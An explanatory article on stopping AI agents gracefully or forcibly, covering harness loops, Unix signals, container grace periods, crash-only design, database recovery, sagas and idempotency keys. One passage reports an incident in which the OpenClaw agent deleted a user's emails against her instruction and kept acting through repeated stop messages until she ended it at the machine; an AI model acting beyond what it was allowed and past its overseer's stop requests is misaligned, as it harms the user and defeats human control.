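# Graceful and forced termination of AI agents

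## What are the two ways to stop an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model specifies. Agents write software, answer customers and sort email, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. The person responsible for an agent may need to stop it before it has finished, for example because the task has changed, the agent is doing damage, or the machine needs a restart. The two ways to do this are *graceful termination*, which works only if the target detects the request and ends itself, and *forced termination*, which comes from outside and works even if the target does nothing.

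An agent can be stopped gracefully, by asking it to stop, or forcibly, by cutting it off. Most real stops are harder to classify because an agent consists of several programs, and the same stop can be forced for one program and only a request for another. Stops are also common. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the logs of one person's use of a desktop agent program showed 40 pieces of work that the person had stopped and 320 that ran to completion.

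### The agent loop

A language model on its own only writes text. To act, it needs a second program, the *harness*, which sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any actions requested there and sends back the result. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that can run the model Claude Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison defines *tools* as functions that the harness makes available to the model, such as one that runs a shell command or one that contacts a payment service. A *tool call* is the model's request that the harness use a tool. The harness also stores the record of the conversation, which the agent needs to resume its work.

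Florida Atlantic University's teaching page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* gives the whole loop in six lines of code. As long as the model's reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and requests another reply. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes the same cycle, except that an agent can also hand the work over to another agent partway through.

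Joshi defines a *step* as one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow it, and a *turn* as all the steps between a message that starts work and the harness handing control back. If someone types "fix the failing test" and reads the answer ten minutes later, that is one turn, which might contain forty steps.

A *side effect* is a change outside the agent that remains after the agent has ended, such as an edited file or a sent email. The model never produces side effects directly. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* explain that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. Stopping the model mid-sentence therefore only wastes some computation, but stopping a tool call partway through can leave a file half written. A *safe point* is a moment when the agent can end with no call unfinished and its state saved. The natural safe point is between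 two steps, provided the harness has already saved a *checkpoint*, a copy of the state from which work can resume.

### The target of a stop

The Texas slides divide each step among three layers of software. The model chooses the next action, the harness checks it against its rules and passes it on, and the operating system or a remote service does the work. In the slides' example, one typed request to OpenAI's coding agent Codex leads to six shell commands. Each is a separate *process*, a running program that the operating system can end individually. So "stop the agent" might mean stopping the model, the harness, or any of the six commands.

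Typing "stop" into the chat is often a graceful stop, because the message goes to the model. The model cannot read the message while it is writing a reply, because the harness fixed its input when it sent the request. By default, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat apps, holds the message until the current tool calls finish and then adds it to the next request. In two of its other modes, according to the OpenClaw documentation, the message waits until the entire run is over. Once the model receives the message, it has to reply without a tool call for the run to stop. If it requests another tool call, such as a deletion, the harness will carry it out.

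The harness can also leave the loop on its own. It sends no further requests, so the model produces no further output. This is a forced stop for the model, but a command that is already running may continue. Joshi tested this on Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, by starting a 30-second command and pressing Ctrl-C after four seconds. In all three runs, Crewroom immediately reported the command as aborted, but it ran to completion, and the harness did not exit until the command finished.

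The operating system can end the harness's process without any help from the harness's code. When Joshi killed Crewroom this way, again four seconds into a 30-second command, the command stopped too in all three runs. Other harnesses may behave differently, and Joshi saw commands in some of them keep running after a crash. A process, job or sub-agent that keeps running after whatever started it has ended is called an *orphan*.

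Killing a local process does not cancel a request already sent to a remote service. If the harness stops after sending a payment request but before receiving a response, the call has an *unknown outcome*, which means that no one can tell from the agent's own record whether it took effect.

| How the stop arrives | For the model | For the harness | For a command already running |
|---|---|---|---|
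| The harness passes a message to the model | Graceful | Not a target | Not a target |
| The harness acts on a stop button or stop phrase | Forced | Graceful | Varies: the harness may end it or let it finish |
| The operating system kills the harness | Forced | Forced | Varies: it may die too or become an orphan |

A stop button overrides the model completely, but the harness has to process the click, so the button does nothing if the harness has frozen.

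The outcome of an incident in February 2026 probably depended on the difference between the first two rows. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting anyway. Yue said that the size of the inbox had triggered compaction, in which a harness replaces old conversation with a summary, and that the summary had left out her instruction. Willison (2026) describes her screenshot, in which she sends "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute apart, starting at 6:01 PM, while the agent keeps issuing commands. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and end it there, as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also records.

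Within days the developers changed how the harness treats such messages. The release notes of OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as new phrases that abort a run, and the current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, covers all three of Yue's messages. Most likely, her words had gone to the model as ordinary text, and the same words would now end the run without involving the model. The phrase must be the whole message, though, so "Stop openclaw, you are deleting everything" would presumably still go to the model.

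### Words that mislead

The name of a stop command is a poor guide to which kind of stop it performs. In Tinytown, a system for running several agents together, the *kill* command only requests a stop. According to the *tt kill* documentation, it sets a flag in a shared database, and the agent finishes its current run, finds the flag at the start of its next round and exits. The developers suggest the command for stuck agents, among other uses, which is odd because an agent that hangs during a run never checks the flag. The flag also expires after an hour, so an agent would apparently miss the request if its current run continued for longer than that.

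Tinytown has two other commands like "kill". *tt stop* makes the same request of every agent at once. *tt close* is supposedly gentler because "kill" does not wait for current work to finish, but according to its manual page, "kill" does wait. None of the three commands interrupts a run in progress.

*Terminate* can also mean a request. In *Ending a livekit agent problem*, a forum thread about the voice-agent framework LiveKit, a reply to Archie_Enstone recommends Python's "terminate" function, which lets the agent finish its current session, and then "kill" if the agent does not exit in time. Both functions work there through signals, short notices that the operating system handles. The *grace period* is the time allowed between a request to stop and a forced stop, and *escalation* is the move from the request to the forced stop when that time runs out.

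The command *stop* can be confusing because its target differs between agents. In Codex, "/stop" ends the commands running in background terminals, according to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*. It is not the command for ending the agent's turn. In Nous Research's Hermes agent, "/stop" also kills background processes, according to the company's *Slash Commands Reference*. In OpenClaw, however, "stop" aborts the agent's run, and background processes need a separate kill. The user asks the agent to perform that kill, so a forced stop of the process depends on a graceful request to the model.

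*Interrupt* has several meanings, even within one company. In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the interface through which other programs control Codex, interrupting a turn ends it. OpenAI used to describe that call as also requesting cancellation of running subprocesses, but since the code change *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, the call has left background terminals running. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an interruption instead pauses the run until a person approves an action, and the run then resumes from the same state. OpenClaw's "interrupt" mode aborts the current run and starts on the newest message.

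OpenAI's guide explains how to resume a turn that was *cancelled* partway, so the term doesn't always mean a permanent stop. A *kill switch* is any means of halting a system quickly, whether by cutting the power or by setting a flag like Tinytown's.

### An example with timings

Suppose a company's agent is closing duplicate customer accounts one at a time. For each account, it refunds the balance, deletes the duplicate row from a database and emails the customer. Each action takes one step, in which the model spends a few seconds generating its reply ("thinking") and the harness then carries out the tool call. The timings in this example are invented.

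| Seconds from the start of the account | Activity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Model thinks | 6 s |
| 6 to 7 | Harness sends the refund | 1 s |
| 7 to 11 | Model thinks | 4 s |
| 11 to 11.2 | Harness deletes the row | 0.2 s |
| 11.2 to 15.2 | Model thinks | 4 s |
| 15.2 to 16 | Harness sends the email | 0.8 s |

The agent spends 16 seconds on each account before starting the next. It processes the whole batch in a single turn, and a stop can arrive at any point during that turn.

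If a forced stop arrives at second 3, this account is untouched and there is nothing to clean up. At second 6.5, the refund is in progress and its outcome is unknown. At second 9, no call is in progress and the harness could save its state and end properly, but the customer has a refund and still has the duplicate account. A safe point for the agent can therefore fall in the middle of the job. Unless someone has programmed the harness to group the three calls that close an account, it has no basis for choosing second 16 over second 9. A model that received the request might finish closing the account before ending its turn.

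What remains can be more or less easy to repair. *Rollback* means restoring state to how it was before the unfinished work began, which a database may be able to do for the deleted row. (Codex's "rollback" call instead removes recent turns from the model's context, which is not the same as restoring the files those turns edited.) *Compensation* means taking a new action to offset an earlier one that can't be rolled back. The usual example is refunding a charge, but here it would be a charge that takes back a mistaken refund, or a second email correcting the first.

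An agent that restarts may repeat an action it has already taken, which is a risk unless the action is *idempotent*, meaning that it has the same effect whether the agent does it once or several times. Deleting a particular row is idempotent, because the row is already gone on the second attempt. Sending a refund is not idempotent unless the payment service recognises the repeat, so an agent that restarts after a stop at second 6.5 might pay the customer twice.

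A graceful stop can leave every account either untouched or properly closed, with the record up to date. But it may come late or never, because the model can keep working or the harness can hang. A forced stop ends its target, but may do so halfway through a refund. How much unfinished work matters depends on why someone wants the agent stopped. If the machine needs a restart, it is worth waiting a few seconds for the agent to finish the current account. If the agent has been closing the wrong customers' accounts, letting it finish the current one means one more customer is wrongly deleted.

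## How do operating systems stop a program, and what does each way leave behind?

The operating system treats a harness, and each shell command it starts, as an ordinary program. Linux and other Unix-like systems stop programs with signals. SIGTERM is a request to stop, which the program can handle in its own way or ignore. SIGKILL ends the program without running any more of its code. On Windows, the system call TerminateProcess forces a program to stop, and a request to stop usually arrives as a Ctrl-C event or a message to close the program's window.

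### SIGTERM and SIGKILL

The shell command "kill", given a process's number, sends SIGTERM unless the user specifies another signal. Service managers and container platforms also send SIGTERM to shut down a service or container. Two other signals make similar requests: SIGINT, sent when a user presses Ctrl-C in a terminal, and SIGHUP, sent when the connection to the terminal is lost. According to the GNU C Library manual, all three signals end the process by default. A program with no code to handle SIGTERM therefore normally ends as soon as it receives one.

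A program can replace the default with a *handler*, a function that runs when the signal arrives. According to *signal(7)* in the Linux man-pages, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks for waiting signals whenever a process is about to return from kernel code to its own code, for instance at the end of a system call. When it finds a signal that has a handler, it saves the point the program had reached, runs the handler, and then resumes the program from that point. A handler can therefore interrupt the program almost anywhere, perhaps halfway through an update to the agent's record, so many handlers only set a flag, which the main loop checks at its next safe point.

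According to the GNU manual, a handler typically saves state, deletes temporary files and restores the terminal's settings. It should then restore the signal's default action and raise the signal again, which ends the program. A process can also block SIGTERM temporarily, and the kernel holds the signal until the process unblocks it. If SIGTERM is sent several times while blocked, the process receives it only once.

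No program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. If programs could, one with a faulty handler might survive every signal, and the operating system would have no reliable way to stop it. GNU's manual recommends SIGKILL only as a last resort, after a request to exit has failed. Linux may also send SIGKILL when the machine runs out of memory, so a harness can receive it when nobody has decided to stop the agent. Programs can't catch SIGSTOP either, but it only pauses a process, which can continue later.

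### When SIGKILL has to wait

Down (2024), in *Creating controllable D state (uninterruptible sleep) processes*, shows that the kernel sometimes delays SIGKILL on purpose, although GNU's manual describes any failure of the signal as an operating system bug. For example, a disk may be copying data directly into a process's memory. If the kernel ended the process and gave that memory to another program, the disk would overwrite the other program's data. The kernel therefore puts the process into *uninterruptible sleep* until the device has finished. This sleep could last indefinitely if the hardware has a fault.

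Linux 2.6.25 added a kind of sleep that a fatal signal can end, which has reduced the problem. Down found 539 lines mentioning this sleep in the kernel's source code. SIGKILL still can't end some waits. Down explains how to create one by freezing a file system and then trying to change something on it. The process remains until someone unfreezes the file system.

If a process outlasts the final SIGKILL, the Linux service manager systemd marks the service as failed and leaves the user to decide what to do next. Rebooting the machine is one option, but it also stops everything else running there. A harness stuck this way is in uninterruptible sleep and runs none of its own code, so it can't start new tool calls. But it still occupies memory and may hold locks, and starting a replacement alongside it may be unsafe.

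### Grace periods in containers

Companies often run agents in *containers*, groups of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. According to Docker's documentation, the command "docker stop" sends SIGTERM to the container's main process, waits, and then sends SIGKILL. The default grace period is 10 seconds for Linux containers and 30 seconds for Windows containers. Setting it to −1 makes Docker wait indefinitely without sending SIGKILL, so a frozen program can keep running.

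Ten seconds is short for an agent. In the earlier example, closing one customer account took 16 seconds. Suppose SIGTERM arrives at second 3 and the harness's handler tries to finish closing the account. Docker sends SIGKILL at second 13, after the harness has sent the refund and deleted the row but before it emails the customer. If the handler had instead abandoned the model's reply and exited at second 3, the account would have been untouched. So a handler that tries to finish its work must account for the time left before SIGKILL.

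Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, allows 30 seconds by default. It groups containers into *pods*, and Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes how it ends one:

1. Someone deletes the pod, and Kubernetes records the deadline.
2. Kubernetes runs the *preStop hook*, if the pod has one. This is a command or web request that the pod's owner supplies, perhaps to save state.
3. When the hook finishes, Kubernetes sends SIGTERM to process 1, the main process, in each container.
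4. At the deadline, it sends SIGKILL to every process still running in any of the pod's containers.

The hook and the program's shutdown share one grace period. Kubernetes' *Container Lifecycle Hooks* gives an example with a grace period of 60 seconds. The hook takes 55 seconds and the program needs another 10 to exit, so SIGKILL arrives five seconds before the program would have finished. A hook that is still running at the deadline gets one two-second extension. In rare cases Kubernetes runs the hook twice, so its actions should be idempotent.

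In a container, SIGTERM goes only to process 1, which causes two common faults. Linux discards a SIGTERM sent to process 1 if that process has no handler for it, so a harness running as process 1 without a handler keeps working through the whole grace period until SIGKILL ends it. If process 1 is instead a shell script that started the harness, the script may not pass the signal on to the harness.

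Kubernetes also has a forced deletion, which, unlike an ordinary deletion, removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that the pod's processes have stopped. Its documentation warns that they "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". For example, if the machine has lost its network connection, an agent could disappear from the operator's list and keep running.

### What the kernel cleans up

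The kernel cleans up the same way whether a process exits by itself or receives SIGKILL. For instance, the Linux man-pages' *_Exit(3p)* specifies that a process's open files close however it ends. This cleanup covers only what the kernel manages for that process.

| What the process had | After the process ends |
|---|---|
| Memory | The kernel frees it |
| Open files and network connections | The kernel closes them |
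| Locks that the kernel keeps for the process | The kernel releases them |
| Lock files | They remain on disk |
| A half-written file | It remains half written |
| Child processes | They can keep running |
| Work on another machine | It can continue |

A *lock file* is an ordinary file whose presence means that other programs should keep out. The version-control program Git creates one while it updates its index of files. If SIGKILL ends Git during the update, the lock file stays, and later Git commands that need the index fail until someone deletes it. The kernel can't delete it because it can't tell a lock file from any other file.

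Child processes also need separate treatment, because they can keep running after their parent ends. They become orphans, and process 1 usually becomes their new parent, as FreeBSD's *_exit* manual page describes.

A harness can stop a command and its children by using a *process group*, a set of processes that a single signal can reach. If the harness starts a test program in a new group, it can later signal the whole group, including any helpers the test program has started. Shells also use process groups, which is why Ctrl-C usually stops every program in a chain of commands.

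Signalling a process group can still leave some processes running, however. A child can move to a new group, as background servers often do, and a signal to the old group then misses it. If someone sends SIGKILL to the harness alone, the harness never runs the code that would have signalled its groups. A container is more reliable because Kubernetes' final SIGKILL reaches every process inside it, whatever its group.

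### Data that survives a kill

Whether a file contains the agent's latest work depends on where the data was when the program stopped. A program first holds new data in its own memory, then passes it to the kernel with the system call *write*. The kernel copies the data to disk later. Another call, *fsync*, makes the kernel copy it immediately and wait for the disk to finish. antirez, the creator of the Redis database, explains that data survives if the process is killed once *write* has succeeded, but survives a power cut only once it is on the disk.

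| Where the data is | After SIGKILL | After a power cut |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own memory | Lost | Lost |
| The kernel's memory, after *write* | Survives | May be lost |
| The disk, after *fsync* | Survives | Normally survives |

Many programs run into the problem in the first row because programming languages often collect small pieces of output in memory and pass them to the kernel in batches. The kernel doesn't pass on an unfinished batch when the process ends, according to the copy of GNU's manual at Linuxtopia. A harness could therefore write a log entry for a payment and lose the entry to SIGKILL a moment later, even though the payment went through.

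The gap between the second and third rows can be long because Linux by default may wait 30 seconds before copying data to disk, antirez writes. Calling *fsync* after every change closes the gap but is slow, so by default Redis calls it once a second for its main log and risks losing up to about two seconds of data. Eaton (2025), in *Things that go wrong with disk IO*, notes that even *fsync* can fail without identifying which write was lost, and that some disks report success for data they never stored. An agent's record needs only *write* to survive the killing of the harness, but it needs *fsync* to survive the whole machine being cut off.

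Data that survives can still be unusable. If SIGKILL arrives while a harness is overwriting its saved conversation record, the file may contain only the start of the new version, or the start of the new version followed by the end of the old one. This is a *torn file*. A power cut can tear even a single *write*, because a disk guarantees only that a single sector is written completely or not at all. Eaton gives the sector size as 512 bytes on older disks and often 4 KiB on modern ones.

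Programmers usually avoid torn files in three steps:

1. Write the complete new version to a temporary file on the same file system.
2. Call *fsync* on the temporary file.
3. Rename the temporary file to the name of the old one.

The kernel performs the replacement in step 3 *atomically*, so other programs find either the old file or the new one under that name. According to Ubuntu's manual page for the rename call, the name is never missing during the replacement. If SIGKILL arrives before step 3, the old version is intact and only a stray temporary file is left behind. Redis saves its snapshots with this procedure. Skipping step 2 makes no difference if the process is killed, but after a power cut the renamed file could be empty or incomplete.

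The technique protects one file at a time. If a tool call edits ten files, SIGKILL can arrive after the fourth rename, leaving four new files and six old ones. Databases can protect a group of changes together, using the recovery methods described in the next section.

### Why Java removed Thread.stop

When the kernel kills a process, it discards all of the process's memory, so no half-finished changes remain there. A *thread* is one of several sequences of instructions that run at the same time within a process and share its memory. Stopping a thread partway through a change leaves the half-changed data in that memory, where the other threads may use it.

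Java used to have a method, Thread.stop, that forced a thread to end. Suppose a thread is moving $50 between two balances in memory. It takes a lock so that no other thread can read the balances, subtracts $50 from the first balance, and then adds $50 to the second. If another thread calls Thread.stop between the subtraction and the addition, the thread moving the money releases its lock as it ends. Other threads can then read the balances, which add up to $50 less than they should.

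OpenJDK's *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation* (2024), from the project that develops Java, calls such data "damaged" and warns that the effects might appear hours or days later. It adds that the stopped thread could in theory repair the data before ending, but the stop could arrive at almost any instruction, and a second stop could interrupt the repair. The developers advised against using Thread.stop from 1998 and disabled it in version 20 of the Java Development Kit. They removed it in version 26, according to OpenJDK's *Release Note*.

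The replacement is *cooperative cancellation*. One thread changes a shared variable to request a stop, and the target thread checks that variable at points its programmer chose, such as after both balances are correct. If the target is waiting for input, calling "interrupt" can wake it to check sooner. This is graceful termination inside a single program. OpenJDK acknowledges that no technique works in general for a thread that ignores the interrupt, and adds that Thread.stop would not have worked on it either.

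For the same reason, a harness that runs several agents as threads of one process cannot safely force one to stop without ending them all. Giving each agent its own process keeps their memory separate, but they still share files and databases. Killing one agent's process can therefore leave half-changed data there for the others, much as Thread.stop did in memory.

### Crash-only software

Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, propose eliminating graceful shutdown, so that programs stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. They reason that no program can avoid every crash, so every program needs a way to recover from one, and once recovery works, a separate shutdown procedure adds code and bugs. The crash must be triggered from outside the program, for instance with SIGKILL, so that it works even when the program's own code does not. Because recovery runs at every start,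 developers find its faults early.

Crashing can also be faster. Candea and Fox timed three systems and lost no important data in any of them:

| System | Clean shutdown and restart | Crash and restart |
|---|---|---|
| RedHat 8 | 104 s | 75 s |
| JBoss 3.0 | 47 s | 39 s |
| Windows XP | 61 s | 48 s |

They call this a casual comparison, and it is weak evidence about software two decades later. They also report that their prototype completed 78% more requests during faults than a version that was not crash-only. But that version also could not restart small components separately, so the gain may come from quick partial restarts rather than from removing the clean shutdown.

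In *Crash-only software* (2006), the Linux developer Valerie Aurora defends the idea but warns against using it as an excuse for careless design. One of her examples is a web browser that saved its settings only on a clean exit, and crashed so often that it hardly ever saved them. Her rule is that shutdown code may speed up the next start, but correctness should not depend on it. She also describes a supposedly crash-only system that stopped by calling its own abort function. Such a program may only ever "crash" after it has finished one request and before it begins the next, so its developers never test recovery from the middle of a request. Developers who tested a harness only with its own stop button would miss the same cases.

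Restarting one component may make others that depend on it fail and restart in turn, according to a blog review, *Crash-only software, HOTOS'03* (2011). To avoid rapid repeated restarts, Kubernetes waits 10 seconds before restarting a failed container, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. Kubernetes has also adopted some crash-only ideas. Its *Pod Lifecycle* for version 1.35 describes an experimental option that restarts all of a pod's containers with no grace period and no preStop hook, and suggests it for batch jobs and AI training.

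Candea and Fox limited their proposal to internet services that handle many short tasks, and said that most requests would have to be idempotent. Agents often fit that description poorly. Suppose a turn has 40 steps of 30 seconds each. If the harness saves a checkpoint after every step, a kill loses at most 30 seconds of work. If it saves only at the end of the turn, a kill at a random moment loses ten minutes of work on average, and the model may make different choices when it repeats the turn. Checkpoints between steps don't help with a long tool call. Killing a 20-minute test run at minute 19 loses 19 minutes of work, when a grace period of just over a minute would have let the run finish.

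For requests that are unsafe to repeat, such as the refund, Candea and Fox suggest rolling back, compensating or accepting the inconsistency. A short grace period would often let the refund finish, avoiding an unknown outcome. But a power cut allows no grace period, so the harness still needs a way to find out whether the refund went through. Candea and Fox are right that a program's correctness can't depend on a clean shutdown. But when repeating work takes a lot of time or computation, a graceful stop is worth having because it leaves less to redo and fewer outcomes to investigate.

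## What can be undone after a stop?

Renaming protects only one file at a time, but databases can protect several changes together with *transactions*. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a group of changes that either *commits*, and all the changes become permanent, or *aborts*, and none of them survive. Until a transaction commits or aborts, locks usually keep other transactions away from the data it changed, so that they don't rely on a change that may be undone.

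If a kill ends the harness during an open transaction, the database is still running and can roll the transaction back. Recovery is harder if the kill ends the database itself, because the database then has to repair its data using only what was already on disk.

### Recovering from a log

A database changes data in memory, in fixed-size blocks called *pages*, and copies the pages to disk later. At any moment the disk may hold half of an unfinished transaction and lack half of a committed one. The database therefore keeps a *log*, a file to which it adds a record of every change, typically with the old value and the new one. *Write-ahead logging* imposes two rules:

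1. The record of a change must reach the disk before the changed page does.
2. A transaction has committed only when all its records, ending with a commit record, are on the disk.

The first rule guarantees that the database has the old value for any change it needs to undo. The second guarantees that it has the new value for any committed change that is missing from the disk.

*ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method based on these rules. IBM built the method into DB2 and other products. Suppose two transactions are moving loyalty points from customers' duplicate accounts to their main ones. T1 moves Ann's 40 points and T2 moves Ben's 25. Each log record has a *log sequence number* (LSN), and each page stores the LSN of the last change made to it.

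| LSN | Transaction | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Checkpoint: no transactions running, all pages on disk up to date |
| 2 | T1 | Page A, Ann's duplicate account: 40 → 0 |
| 3 | T2 | Page B, Ben's duplicate account: 25 → 0 |
| 4 | T1 | Page C, Ann's main account: 10 → 50 |
| 5 | T1 | Commit |
| 6 | T2 | Page D, Ben's main account: 5 → 30 |

A kill stops the database just after record 6 reaches the disk, so T1 has committed and T2 has not. The database had already copied pages A and B to disk, but not C or D. The four accounts should hold 80 points in total, but on disk they hold 15. When the database restarts, ARIES reads the log in three passes.

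The *analysis* pass reads the log from the checkpoint to the end. It finds that T1 committed and T2 didn't, and that the disk's copies of pages A to D may be out of date. The earliest change that might be missing from disk is the one in record 2.

The *redo* pass starts there and compares each record's LSN with the one on its page. Page A has LSN 2 and page B has LSN 3, so those changes are already present. Pages C and D have lower LSNs than records 4 and 6, so the database repeats both changes, including the one from the unfinished T2.

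The *undo* pass goes backwards through T2's changes. It returns Ben's main account to 5 points and then his duplicate account to 25.

| Page | On disk at the kill | After redo | After undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Ann's duplicate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, Ben's duplicate | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| C, Ann's main | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| D, Ben's main | 5 | 30 | 5 |

All 80 points are back. Redoing T2's change before undoing it takes extra work, but it puts every page into exactly the state it had at the kill. The undo pass can then reverse each change without checking whether it had reached the disk.

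The database could be killed again during recovery, so the undo pass logs its own work. For each change it reverses, it writes a *compensation log record*, which points to the next change to reverse. Despite its name, this record is part of rollback. If the database is killed after reversing record 6, the next recovery follows the pointer to record 3 and does not reverse record 6 again. This matters when a log stores operations such as "add 25 points" instead of old and new values, because subtracting the 25 points twice would leave Ben's main account at −20.

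### Several databases at once

A log protects a single database, so if a piece of work changes two, a kill could leave one committed and the other aborted. *Two-phase commit* prevents this with a coordinator, which first asks each database to prepare. A database that can commit saves what it needs in its log and reports that it is prepared, after which it can no longer abort on its own. If every database is prepared, the coordinator tells them all to commit. Otherwise, it tells them to abort. Gray compares this to a wedding, where the minister pronounces the couple married only after both have said "I do".

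If the coordinator stops after a database has agreed to commit but before the decision arrives, that database is *in doubt*. It can't commit, because another database may have refused, or abort, because the others may have committed already, so it has to wait and keep its locks. Restarting the database doesn't help. In the method that Mohan and colleagues describe, the log records which locks the transaction held so that the database can take them again. If the harness were the coordinator, killing it at the wrong moment could lock other programs out of the locked records until the harness restarted or an administrator intervened.

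Two-phase commit also needs every participant to support it. A company can arrange that for its own databases, but an outside payment or email service is unlikely to let a customer's agent hold locks on its data.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

Some actions can't be undone, even with a log. Gray calls an action *protected* if the system can undo it, such as changing a database, and *real* if nothing can undo it, such as dispensing cash. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, his examples of real actions were drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

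Many side effects fall between those two. Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, distinguish rollback, which leaves no evidence that the action ever happened, from compensation, which leaves the action on record and adds a correction. The three actions that close a duplicate account in the earlier example then belong to three classes:

| Class | Possible repair | Example |
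|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Rollback restores the earlier state | The deleted row, until its transaction commits |
| Compensable | A new action offsets the first one | The refund, which a new charge can take back |
| Irreversible | A follow-up can only explain or apologise | The email, once the customer has read it |

How an action can be undone can change within seconds. Once a database deletion commits, it can't be rolled back, and someone has to insert the row again from a saved copy. Colombo and Pace describe a bookshop that can cancel a delivery until the courier sets out, after which it can only send an apology. The content of an action matters too. A second email is enough to correct a wrong date in the first, but not to make up for disclosing another customer's bank details.

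Putting the whole account closure into one database transaction would keep the deletion reversible until the end, but the database would hold its locks for up to 16 seconds, 14 of which the model spends thinking. Other programs that needed the same rows would have to wait. Gray wrote in 1981 that transactions at airlines and banks lasted a second or two. He warned that *deadlocks*, in which two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds, become more frequent with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size would mean 16 times as many. An agent's harness will therefore usually commit each tool call separately, and most of what a stopped agent leaves behind can no longer be rolled back.

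### Sagas

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* for work that is too long for one transaction. A saga is a sequence of small transactions, each of which commits separately and has its own compensation. A program runs one like this:

1. It carries out a step, which commits.
2. It stores the step's compensation with the details it will need, such as a copy of the deleted row.
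3. If every step succeeds, it discards the compensations.
4. If a step fails, it runs the stored compensations, usually starting with the newest.

If a program is killed after it completes a step but before it stores the compensation (the action that would reverse the step), the compensation is lost. A program that has to survive kills should therefore store the compensation before the step or in the same transaction. Gray had already suggested something similar, a log in which each small transaction records the name and details of the action that would reverse it.

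Running compensations in reverse order matters when one step depends on another. In Colombo and Pace's bookshop example, the program reduces the stock count before the staff pack the books. If the customer's order fails, the staff have to unpack the books before the program raises the count again. Otherwise, the program would list books as available while they are still in a parcel. If steps don't depend on each other, their compensations can run at the same time.

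Some sagas reach a point after which going back makes no sense. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* calls the step at that point the *pivot*. Steps before it need compensations, and steps after it must be safe to retry until they succeed. In the account closure, the deletion could be the pivot. If a kill arrives at second 9, after the refund but before the deletion, the recovery program charges the refund back. If it arrives at second 12, after the deletion, the program sends the email. With a pivot, the program can decide whether to go back or forward by reading the saga's log, without calling the model.

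That rule suits a crash better than a deliberate stop. If someone killed the agent because it was closing the wrong accounts, the right response is to compensate even after the pivot. The log doesn't record why the agent was killed, so whoever stops it has to supply the reason.

### Why compensation is not undo

A saga lacks the isolation that locks provide. Each step's changes are visible as soon as the step commits, so other people and programs may use them before the compensation runs. A customer may have spent the refund, or a report may have counted customers while the row was missing.

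For this reason, restoring the old value can do harm, as Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* warns. Suppose a customer has $100 in store credit and the agent mistakenly adds $30. The customer then spends $50, leaving $80. Restoring the old balance of $100 would cancel out the purchase. Subtracting $30 gives the correct balance of $50, because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. Few changes can be reversed this easily. If two programs have rewritten the same paragraph, for example, no simple formula removes only the first rewrite.

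Compensation can also have side effects. A bank may charge a fee for returning a transfer, and even without a fee, the account's history will show two transfers where there should have been none.

The compensation can also fail. If the customer had spent $120 instead of $50, only $10 would remain, and the program couldn't take back $30 without overdrawing the account. Microsoft recommends recording the compensation's progress, making each step idempotent so the program can retry it, and alerting a person if retries keep failing. Gray's last resort was also a message to a human, "Help, I can't handle this". Colombo and Pace found that several formal models allow compensations to have their own compensations, but that real cases rarely need them.

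Since compensation is unreliable, it is better to avoid needing it. Microsoft advises placing irreversible steps after all the important checks have passed, and retrying a failed step before compensating for the earlier ones. It also suggests looking for an alternative to undoing the work. If a travel site has booked three flights and then finds the hotel full, most customers would rather have a different hotel than lose their flights, though Microsoft leaves that choice to the customer.

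### Unknown outcomes

A compensation is only appropriate if the original action happened, and after a kill that may be unclear. In the account closure, a kill at second 6.5 interrupts the refund, which leaves three possibilities:

- The request never reached the payment service, so there is no refund.
- The service received the request and failed partway through.
- The service made the refund, but its reply never reached the harness.

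The harness's record is the same in all three cases. Repeating the request could refund the customer twice, but the customer might never be paid if it isn't repeated. Reversing the refund without checking that it went through could charge a customer who never received it.

Slow networks cause the same problem even when nothing is killed, because a harness that stops waiting after 30 seconds has no record of whether the request took effect. Even a reply may leave this unclear. *Advanced error handling*, from the online payments company Stripe, advises treating a request that returns error 500, a general server fault, as indeterminate, because the operation may have had effects before it failed.

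Databases also have a small version of this problem. If the connection breaks after the commit record reaches the disk but before the confirmation reaches the harness, the transaction has committed but the harness has no record that it did. The harness can usually check by reading the data.

### Idempotency keys

The most common remedy is to make the request safe to repeat. An *idempotency key* is a unique value that the caller attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft for an internet standard, set out how the caller and the service should behave. For the refund, it would work like this:

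1. The harness generates a random key and saves it to disk along with the exact request.
2. It sends the request with the key.
3. The service finds that the key is new, makes the refund and stores the result under the key.
4. If no reply arrives, the harness sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without making a second refund.

If the second request arrives while the service is still processing the first, the service should return a "conflict" error, and the harness can wait and retry. If a request reuses the key with different details, such as a different amount, the service should reject it.

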